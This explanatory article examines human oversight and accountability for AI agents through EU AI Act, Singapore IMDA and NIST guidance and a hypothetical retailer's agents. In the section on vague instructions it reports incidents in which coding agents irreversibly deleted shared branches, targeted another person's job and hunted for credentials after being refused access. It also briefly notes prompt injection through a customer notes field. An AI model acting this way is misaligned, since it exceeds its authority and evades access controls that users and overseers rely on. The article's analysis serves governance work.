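# Human oversight and accountability for AI systems that act in digital environments

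## What changes when an AI system acts

Human oversight and accountability are principles in most frameworks for responsible AI, which are the laws, standards and guidance that governments and public bodies use to influence how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, check, stop and correct a system while it is in use. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain and justify what happened, and to bear the consequences. For a long time, most systems covered by these principles produced something for a person to read, such as a credit score, a translation or a sales forecast. Some systems now edit files, run commands, change databases, send messages and use websites. These are usually called AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over several steps by taking actions in software, data or online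 services.

The frameworks differ in legal force. The OECD AI Principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are a recommendation to governments that no court enforces. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance for organisations on finding and managing the risks of their systems. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, but its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Singapore's two model frameworks are voluntary guidance. The general one was first published in 2019 and updated in 2020, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and the one for agents dates from January 2026.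 Although this guidance is voluntary, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

### How text becomes an action

A hypothetical retailer has many duplicate records in its customer database. For example, the same woman appears as J. Okafor at an old address and as Joy Okafor at a new one. The retailer assigns an AI agent to make the 5,000 merges needed. The agent can read, merge and delete customer records, and email customers.

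The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the newer of the Singapore documents, from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks this sort of agent into components. The central one is a language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots, which works out what to do next. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. The retailer might instruct its agent to merge records that belong to the same person and keep the latest address. Memory holds information from earlier steps or jobs, such as which pairs of records the agent has already dealt with. A chatbot can have all of these too, but it may lack tools, the programs through which an agent reaches other systems. The retailer's agent has the functions of the customer database and an email account as its tools.

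The model itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software runs the tools. It sends the model the task, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a request to use one of those tools, written in a fixed format. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. For the retailer, the name might be "merge records" and the input might be two customer numbers, one to keep and one to merge into it. The software runs the merge in the database and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer, and the process repeats until there are no more calls.

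When an AI system requests a change to a database, software controls whether and when the change is made. Who runs that software depends on the tool. For most tools, the organisation that built the application runs the operation, and it can program the application to refuse the request or hold it until a person has reviewed it. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the application normally receives the results only once the operation is complete. A retailer that wants to check actions before they happen can therefore add the check only to tools that its own software runs, and has to leave the others switched off.

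Suppose the retailer had instead bought a system that only lists likely duplicates. It could use the same model and make the same mistake, such as treating a father and son with the same name and address as one customer. An employee would read that entry on the list and could strike it out. The agent would move the son's orders into the father's account, and perhaps email a confirmation, before any employee had reviewed the match.

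*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws the same line between a financial adviser program that recommends trades and one that executes them. It calls an environment "mediated" when a system can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries. It rates an agent's efficacy, meaning its power to change its surroundings, from 0 to 5, and moving from a mediated to a physical environment adds one point at every level of power above mere observation. The other categories are simulated environments, which have controlled boundaries and can often be reset, and physical environments, which have tangible objects. The retailer's live customer database fits neither. The physical category is probably the closer match, since changes to the database persist and affect real people without a human intermediary, and an assessor who classed it as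 "simulated" because it is only software would rate the agent too low.

### What an agent can do and how much it decides

The list-making system needs to read customer records. The agent also needs to write, which means changing something in the database or a customer's inbox. Software can treat the two kinds of access differently. Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes how an application might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before using a destructive one. The server needs to be trusted because whoever supplies the tool also supplies the label.

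Reading can also cause harm when an agent is able to send information. The same post quotes a commenter's proposal that software should never let one run combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The retailer's agent combines all three. It can send email, and it reads customers' details, which may include text that customers typed into a notes field. If a customer typed an instruction there to email him other people's addresses, the agent would be able to do so.

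An agent's action space is everything it is technically able to do, as determined by its tools and access rights. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to act. The retailer can adjust the two separately. Removing the delete function would shrink the action space, but the agent would still choose its own merges. If an employee had to approve each merge, the agent would have less autonomy but the same functions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also distinguishes autonomy from skill, since an agent that performs well on tests still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. IMDA describes agents at the upper end of the range for action space. Their main tool is a whole computer with a browser, which lets them do more or less anything a person could do at the same screen.

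Writers use "authority" and "autonomy" in different senses, which can mislead. IMDA treats "authority" as another word for action space, while a narrower use limits it to what an agent has permission to do. It is better to keep the two apart because, as in the retailer's case, an agent may be able to delete records when its instruction mentions only merging and nobody has said that it may delete. For "autonomy", *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older sense from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. An agent that followed its designers' matching rules to the letter would have very little autonomy in that sense, even if it ran all night unsupervised. Oversight is concerned with which decisions people have left to the system, regardless of where it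 got the knowledge to make them.

The terms for a person's role in overseeing a system come from weapons and other safety-critical systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. There are also finer degrees of oversight. In the retailer's job, an employee who spends ten seconds on each merge needs almost fourteen hours to approve all 5,000. If she only watches, and the agent completes one merge a second, a matching error that takes her five minutes to notice may have affected 300 merges.

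People also use the phrases loosely. The Model Context Protocol specification advises that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the ability to deny tool calls. This could mean that every call waits for an answer, or only that someone could have objected in time. The developers use "should" for this recommendation, but on the same page they use "must" for certain technical data that has to accompany each request. They leave each application free to choose how, or whether, its users take part.

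### Answering for it afterwards

Oversight happens while the system runs, and accountability mostly comes later. Accountability needs a more exact definition because people use the word for almost anything good. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, likened it to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed reserving the word for one kind of relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

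A forum in this definition is a specific person or body, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not be the body that gave the actor its task, and a court usually is not. The obligation can be informal, but an actor that is free to say whatever it likes, or nothing, is not giving an account. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that without the possibility of consequences an organisation is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anybody. The definition also implies that transparency is not enough for accountability. If the retailer published a list of every merge each month but no one had the standing to question it, the retailer would still not be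 accountable to anyone.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. A company that advertises its "accountable AI" is claiming the virtue. Whether the mechanism also exists depends on who can demand an explanation from the company and what consequences it could then face.

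Under the narrow definition, oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. If the agent runs overnight with nobody watching and merges the accounts of forty strangers, there is no oversight, but a month later the data protection authority may still demand an explanation, find it poor and fine the retailer. An employee who watches every merge and stops the job at the first error provides good oversight, but there is no accountability if no manager, regulator or customer will ever ask what went wrong and nothing would follow if they did. In practice, accountability tends to encourage oversight. Bovens grants that accountability also serves prevention, and a retailer that expects to answer for bad merges has a reason to assign somebody to watch the agent.

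Bovens was writing about European public institutions, so applying his argument to private companies and their software extends it. The extension seems fair for companies, because his actor can be an organisation as well as an individual and none of his conditions depends on public office. It does not work for the agent itself, which can generate a paragraph that reads like a justification but has no money, job or reputation to lose. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, also argues that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. It specifies that this entity can be a person or a company, but never an AI system alone. It also mentions more radical proposals, such as legal personhood for agents with compulsory insurance.

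The people and organisations around the agent include providers, deployers and users. A provider develops and supplies an AI system or model. In the example, the software firm that sells the agent is a provider, and so is the laboratory that rents the underlying model to that firm. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as the retailer does here. A user sets the agent a particular task, and here that is the employee who typed the instruction about duplicates. If the retailer had assembled the agent itself, it would also have taken on much of the provider's role. IMDA's map of the supply chain also includes companies that supply tools, which here would include the maker of the customer database.

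Shavit and colleagues use the terms a little differently. Their "system deployer" builds and operates the system around a model, so the term covers both the software firm and any retailer that builds its own agent. They use an invented case to show how responsibility can spread across the roles, so that each party can blame the others. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the system deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, and the user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent.

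Joy Okafor, who has none of these roles, is an outsider, meaning a person who is affected by the agent's actions but did not deploy or instruct it. She may first learn that the agent exists when she receives its email.

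## What existing frameworks require and what they assume

Under the EU AI Act, the software firm is a provider and the retailer is a deployer. Most of the Act's human oversight duties apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, based on what they are for. The European Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions cover agents and applies the same high-risk test to them, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

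### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can fall into the high-risk category in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or the product itself, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also fall into the category if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Only the listed uses count, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), although the Commission has a limited power to amend the list.

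Merging duplicate customer records is not on the list, so the retailer's agent is probably not high-risk. Because it emails customers, it may have to meet the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026. But the Act's article on human oversight does not require that a person be able to stop the agent from merging a father's account with his son's.

Suppose the retailer buys a second agent to fill warehouse jobs. It reads 2,000 applications, scores each one, emails rejections and books interviews with the remaining applicants. Annex III lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so this agent is high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter had to approve every rejection. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and gives the example of a ranking tool whose users can override it. The Act requires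 human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to avoid the classification.

Narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt. A program that only converts CVs to one file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories, may qualify if it does not profile people. The European Commission would treat a hiring agent split into a converter, a scorer and a mailer as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so the provider could not claim the exemption for the harmless parts separately. The Commission applies the same rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

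Agents for general office work are harder to classify. The Act goes by the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, contracts, technical documentation and advertising. If those materials present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would class it as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the retailer's record-merging agent is a general office agent whose marketing does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the retailer may be deploying a high-risk system even though it uses the agent only to merge duplicates.

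In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) welcome this part of the draft, because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the category just by describing its agent in the right way. They expect hard cases to remain, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff falls under "vocational training". They also cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, in which nearly 40 percent had no clear classification. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the share may be lower now.

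The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines cover only how to classify systems as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on who is responsible for what along the supply chain.

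None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For the uses in Annex III, including hiring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market at the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a good deal for agents, because a provider may replace the underlying model several times a year, and someone will have to decide whether a new model is a significant design change.

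### The abilities in Article 14

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both.

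Article 14(4) lists what the people who carry out the oversight must be able to do. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through these abilities one by one in a guide for companies. For a recruiter who oversees the hiring agent, they would come to something like this:

- She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. She would need to know that the agent reads scanned CVs badly, for instance, and have some way of noticing that it has rejected everyone with a foreign degree.
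- She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions.
- She must be able to interpret the output correctly. An agent's output includes its tool calls, so she would need to know that a request to set an applicant's status to 4 sends a rejection.
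- She must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She could handle one application herself, or invite somebody whom the agent had turned down.
- She must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The recruiter must therefore be able to overrule the agent, but Article 14(4) does not require her to review any rejection before it goes out. The Act requires a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to identify a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

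### What the deployer has to do

The retailer has duties of its own as the hiring agent's deployer. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Assigning a junior recruiter who needs approval from three managers to overrule the agent would not meet this requirement. Under Article 26(5), the retailer must monitor the agent on the basis of the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the agent. It must also report serious incidents under the same paragraph and keep the agent's logs under Article 26(6).

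Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these provisions require providers to design for oversight and tell deployers what measures to take, but that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice." In their view, the general duty to follow a provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight arrangements. They read Article 26(5) as requiring deployers to observe the system passively and suspend its use when a risk appears. On this reading, the only explicit oversight duty left to the deployer is to assign competent people.

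The text of the Act counts against the strong version of this claim. Article 26(1), as printed in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures. Article 26(3) then protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider." That protection would be strange if the deployer had no duty to implement the measures. Article 26(3) creates no duty by itself, as Gardhouse and colleagues could point out, but Article 26(1) does.

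A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend, because the deployer's duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, a retailer that lets the agent send rejections unreviewed is in breach. If they only recommend that staff review outcomes regularly, a manager who skims a list every Friday has probably complied, although by then the rejections are several days old. A provider that sells its agent as a way to save time has an incentive to write the looser instruction. Gardhouse and colleagues have good reason to consider this duty too weak, since the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

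### Where the rules fit agents badly

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that its rules rest on assumptions that work for conventional systems, such as a credit-scoring model, but can easily fail for agents. Their article is a legal analysis that relies on others' research about agents. Some of the assumptions look much weaker than others.

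Monitoring a system helps only if a person can follow what it is doing in time to react. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with agents that work at superhuman speed, interact with other agents, or reason in ways that people do not fully understand. If the hiring agent spends five seconds on each application, it finishes all 2,000 in under three hours, while a recruiter who gives each one three minutes needs a hundred hours. She cannot follow each decision, but she could follow totals, such as the rejection rate for each type of degree, if the provider built a screen to show them. The assumption could therefore still hold for patterns, which she would need to see to catch a bias against foreign degrees.

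A credit-scoring model is easy to halt in a safe state because switching it off leaves nothing half done. If the recruiter stops the hiring agent after 900 applications, some applicants have rejections, some have interviews and the rest have heard nothing, so it is not obvious what the safe state would be. On this point, Gardhouse and colleagues are most convincing about irreversible actions. They also object that a kill switch works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, but this applies to automatic switches, not to a button that a person presses when something looks wrong.

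Article 14(4) also requires that people be able to disregard an output. This is easy when the output is a score on a screen, but an agent's output is often a tool call, such as one that emails a rejection to an applicant, and it is too late to disregard the call once the software has run it. This is probably the clearest mismatch between the Act's wording and agents. It is also the easiest to fix, since the software that runs the tools can hold a call until somebody has looked at it. However, holding calls delays the agent's work, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the point of using an agent.

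Under the Act, a provider must decide what a system is for, and assess it, before putting it on the market. With an agent, an employee can change that purpose by typing a sentence. If someone at the retailer told the record-merging agent to sort applications for Christmas jobs, the retailer would be using it for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. But this rule helps only if somebody at the retailer notices the change, and the employee who gave the instruction may never have heard of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses.

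A system's risk may change with its setting even when its purpose stays the same. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. An improved version with a second agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system ran a machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The case illustrates how a test in one setting can mislead a provider about another, although it covers only two offices. Some of the Act's duties allow for this, such as continuous risk management by the provider and monitoring by the deployer. Others are closer to a single check, such as the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers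 must make before first using a system.

The Act also assigns each duty to a role, such as model provider, system provider or deployer. One can usually work out who has which role for a given agent, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the party with the duty may lack the information to carry it out. The firm that sells the hiring agent has to enable recruiters to interpret its output and detect its failures. To do this, the firm needs detailed knowledge of the underlying model, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not make model developers disclose enough. Developers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess but contains little on concrete means of control, such as emergency stops.

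The retailer that started using its record-merging agent for job applications could be even worse off, because by law it would now be the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build. The original provider would normally have to supply technical documentation, a list of known failure modes and access for testing, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. In that case, the retailer would have all of a provider's obligations and no right to help from the firm that understands the agent.

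### The reply that Article 14 is proportionate

Article 14 can be defended on its wording, because it requires effective oversight but leaves the method open. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". AESIA is similarly flexible in its guide, accepting that human intervention in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks and governance need to be.

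On this reading, Article 14 requires providers to build agents that people can follow and halt, at least for high-risk uses. It does not assume that every agent already allows this. If an agent is too fast for anyone to oversee, the provider may not sell it for use in hiring until the provider has slowed it down or made it hold its rejections for review.

This is a good answer to the charge that Article 14 cannot work for agents, but a weaker answer to the charge that Article 14 is too vague to guide anybody. Most providers assess their own compliance, and no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale. Under the Act's wording, a provider could call a weekly summary of rejections proportionate to the risk, and a critic could reply that oversight commensurate with the level of autonomy must mean more oversight for a system that acts alone.

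Technical standards are supposed to narrow that room. The law presumes that a system meets a requirement if its provider follows the corresponding harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's research service keeps up to date.

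The standard on human oversight is still a draft. AESIA's guide, from December 2025, refers to a single document, prEN 18229-1, that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from May 2026, that document has the narrower title "Logging". Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, invited public comments on it until 7 October 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN describes its contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That makes the draft more useful to the firm that sells the hiring agent than to a retailer that only uses it. It also may not settle how much oversight is enough. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the standards work on accuracy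 offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell.

### Voluntary guidance from Singapore and NIST

The record-merging agent probably falls outside the EU's oversight duties, but it closely resembles an example used in Singapore. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of IMDA's framework, gives updating a customer database as an example of an action that brings new risks. The framework has no high-risk category and is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. IMDA holds that the existing principles of AI governance still apply to agents, but that organisations need to translate them into practice.

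IMDA's advice to organisations has four parts. They should assess and limit the risks at the outset by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should make people meaningfully accountable, partly by defining checkpoints where someone must approve an action. They should use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of services it may reach. They should also help people use agents responsibly, through transparency and training.

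Starting with limits on the agent reduces reliance on an overseer, who can be slow or distracted. Article 14 is mostly about what that person can do once the system is running. Under the Singapore approach, the retailer would first ask whether an agent that merges records needs a delete function at all. If the retailer removes the function, nobody has to notice a wrongful deletion in time. The EU Act's risk management duties could lead a provider to the same decision, but only for high-risk systems.

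IMDA released version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May 2026. Several of the changes, which the law firm Baker McKenzie lists, address the difficulties that Gardhouse and colleagues find in the EU Act. The new version separates the responsibilities of companies that provide platforms from those of companies that build systems and applications on them. It recommends strict procedures for managing changes, so that a small modification does not cascade into a larger problem. It also suggests that organisations counter automation bias by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. If the retailer's recruiter approved 400 rejections in a row at two seconds each, her manager would have reason to ask whether she was reading them.

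The revision also distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from controls that depend on the model or its instructions. Instructing the retailer's agent never to delete records works only as long as the model complies, whereas removing the delete function is a structural control. Another addition concerns the loss of skills. If agents take over entry-level work, staff may forget how to do a critical process by hand and be unable to continue when the agent fails or somebody has to switch it off. Article 14 does not address this, although a stop button is of limited use to a company that can no longer do the work without the agent.

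The weakness of the Singapore framework is that it is voluntary. Companies and government agencies have contributed case studies of how they apply it, which suggests that the advice is workable. However, the case studies are self-reported and do not show that agents under the framework cause less harm than other agents.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general than Singapore's. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the record-merging agent, the retailer might decide who is responsible for it, work out whom a wrong merge would affect, test how often it merges two different people, and act on the results. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, observe that the framework sets out what an organisation's controls should achieve but deliberately doesn't specify how to enforce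 them while an agent is running. The retailer could document its work on all four functions and still have no software that blocks a bad merge. Joshi and colleagues are promoting their own enforcement system, so they have an interest in finding this gap, but their description fits a framework meant for every kind of AI.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that agent-specific standards are still being written, so the initiative gives the retailer little to apply yet. US banks are in a similar position. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued new guidance on managing model risk, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators still hold each bank responsible for governing the systems the guidance leaves out.

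## Authority: what a system may do without asking

The frameworks largely let each organisation decide what its agent may do without asking. This is the agent's authority, meaning what somebody entitled to give permission has allowed it to do.

Authority differs from technical access, as the record-merging agent's delete function showed, and from the user's goal. An employee who asks the agent to merge duplicates wants a tidy database. Deleting every customer who has not ordered for five years would make the database tidier, but she did not ask for that. If the agent deletes them and she is pleased, it still acted without authority. Her satisfaction comes too late to guide the agent, and it depends partly on luck, such as whether the accountant needed those records.

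Taken literally, this definition would stop most work, because no instruction names every step. Permission to merge two records has to include permission to read them. An organisation can also give standing permissions that apply to every job. The difficult cases are steps that no standing permission covers, where it is unclear whether the instruction includes them.

### Vague instructions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such cases from an internal log of incidents in the company's own use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic used them in designing an automated reviewer, a program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

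One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep branches on their own computers and on a shared server, where colleagues may rely on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and gave a command to delete them. It had the necessary access, and deleting them was one way to clean up. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion was irreversible.

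Another user said "cancel my job," meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs there, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly authorised this type of action, but the agent had no authority over that particular job, which could have belonged to somebody else. If the retailer's employee asked the agent to merge "the two Okafor accounts" and the database held three, she would have authorised a merge, but not of whichever two accounts the agent thought most likely.

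In a third case, the system refused the agent access partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, the agent searched settings and configuration files for other credentials (passwords or digital keys). Any it found would have worked and served the user's goal, but somebody might have issued them for a different task.

Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to check whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This strict rule applies mostly to actions that could do real damage, because most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code has standing permission to read files and to edit those inside the project folder, where programmers can review the changes and restore earlier versions.

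This suggests that vague instructions should generally be read as authorizing steps that are easy to undo, but not the most drastic action the words could cover. The drawback is that a user who did want the server's branches deleted has to answer a question first. Answering takes a few seconds, whereas a colleague might need days to rewrite lost work.

Authority is hard to judge, even for a reviewer built for this purpose. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request did not mention. In other cases, it took the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

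### Wrong actions and unauthorised actions

IMDA separates erroneous actions from unauthorised ones. An agent that books an appointment on the wrong date has made an error, while one that skips an approval required by company policy has acted without authority, even if the result is perfect. If the retailer's agent merges a father's account with his son's, the action is erroneous but of a kind the agent had permission to take. If it deletes a worthless record, the action is unauthorised even though it does the database no harm.

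The two problems need different remedies. Better matching rules would reduce the wrong merges but would not prevent the deletions. A more capable model might even be better at finding credentials that nobody gave it.

Anthropic classifies dangerous actions by cause. It separates overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how far an action's effects will reach. But an action can be both mistaken and unauthorised. For example, an agent may delete a branch that it believes is its own but that belongs to the user's colleague. The deletion is also unauthorised because the user did not intend to give the agent control over the colleague's work.

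### How organisations limit authority

IMDA prefers structural controls to instructions and recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. For instance, a programming agent with up-to-date documentation may not need to search the web. Least privilege narrows the gap between access and authority, so fewer decisions depend on how the agent interprets an instruction.

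Read-only access is a simple way to limit what an agent can do. A retailer's agent might need to see past orders to judge whether two customer records belong to the same person, but it has no reason to change the orders. The retailer can therefore let it read the orders but change only the customer records.

Organisations can also keep a test system separate from the production system, the live one that customers and staff depend on. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. If the credentials for the test copy do not work on the live database, an agent that confuses the two can damage only the copy. However, a separate test system may hide problems if it differs from the live one. IMDA advises organisations to make tests realistic, but to weigh that against the risk of giving an agent access too early to tools that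 affect the real world.

Spending limits restrict how much money a system may move. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, set at total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The limit would prevent a payment of ten times the normal payroll, but by itself it would not prevent a salary from going to the wrong account.

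The director's credential covers only one payroll cycle. IMDA recommends that permissions expire after a set time or at the end of a session. If the retailer's agent had access only for the weekend of the merging job, an employee who found the agent in March could not use it to alter customer records.

Authority becomes harder to control when one agent gives work to another. IMDA advises that agents should not normally be able to transfer their permissions, and that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. For example, a junior employee who cannot see salaries should not be able to get them by asking an agent. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested this kind of access limit for a Singapore property company. It logged in to seven accounts with different access rights, asked indirect questions about business areas each account was not supposed to see,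 and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

Suppose the retailer's agent passes part of its job to a helper agent with the instruction "delete the leftover records." To the helper, this looks like a clear order from its user, although no person gave it. Anthropic found this problem in its own system. Its automated reviewer now checks a task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still visible. The reviewer checks again when the helper returns its results, in case the helper has read a malicious instruction while working, but at that stage it can only attach a warning for the main agent.

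Least privilege can also make agents less useful. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate teams, for instance by warning engineers that an upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. It places much tighter restrictions on the agent that talks to the public. IMDA points out that most current access systems assign fixed permissions, while an agent's needs may change from one step to the next. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping, and whoever manages it will be tempted to give it access to everything.

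### Degrees of human involvement

Limits on tools and data still leave open how much the agent decides within them. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, which would look roughly like this for the retailer:

| Degree | What the person does | Retailer's merging job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An employee approves each of the 5,000 merges |
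| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over or pause the work at any time | She approves each batch of merges and handles some customers herself |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or deals with failures | She approves deletions and cases the agent cannot resolve |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the work later | The agent finishes the job and she checks a sample |

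IMDA adapted these levels from the Knight First Amendment Institute's paper on levels of autonomy, which has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA leaves out the consultant, who gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work, but may have no way to take over directly. At the lowest level, the Knight Institute's operator plans and calls on the agent for help, whereas IMDA's operator reviews what the agent proposes.

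Despite its strict-sounding name, "approver" is the second-highest level of autonomy in both schemes, because the agent asks only about critical steps or problems it cannot solve. The Knight First Amendment Institute defines its observer level more starkly than IMDA does, as one where the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other way to influence the agent.

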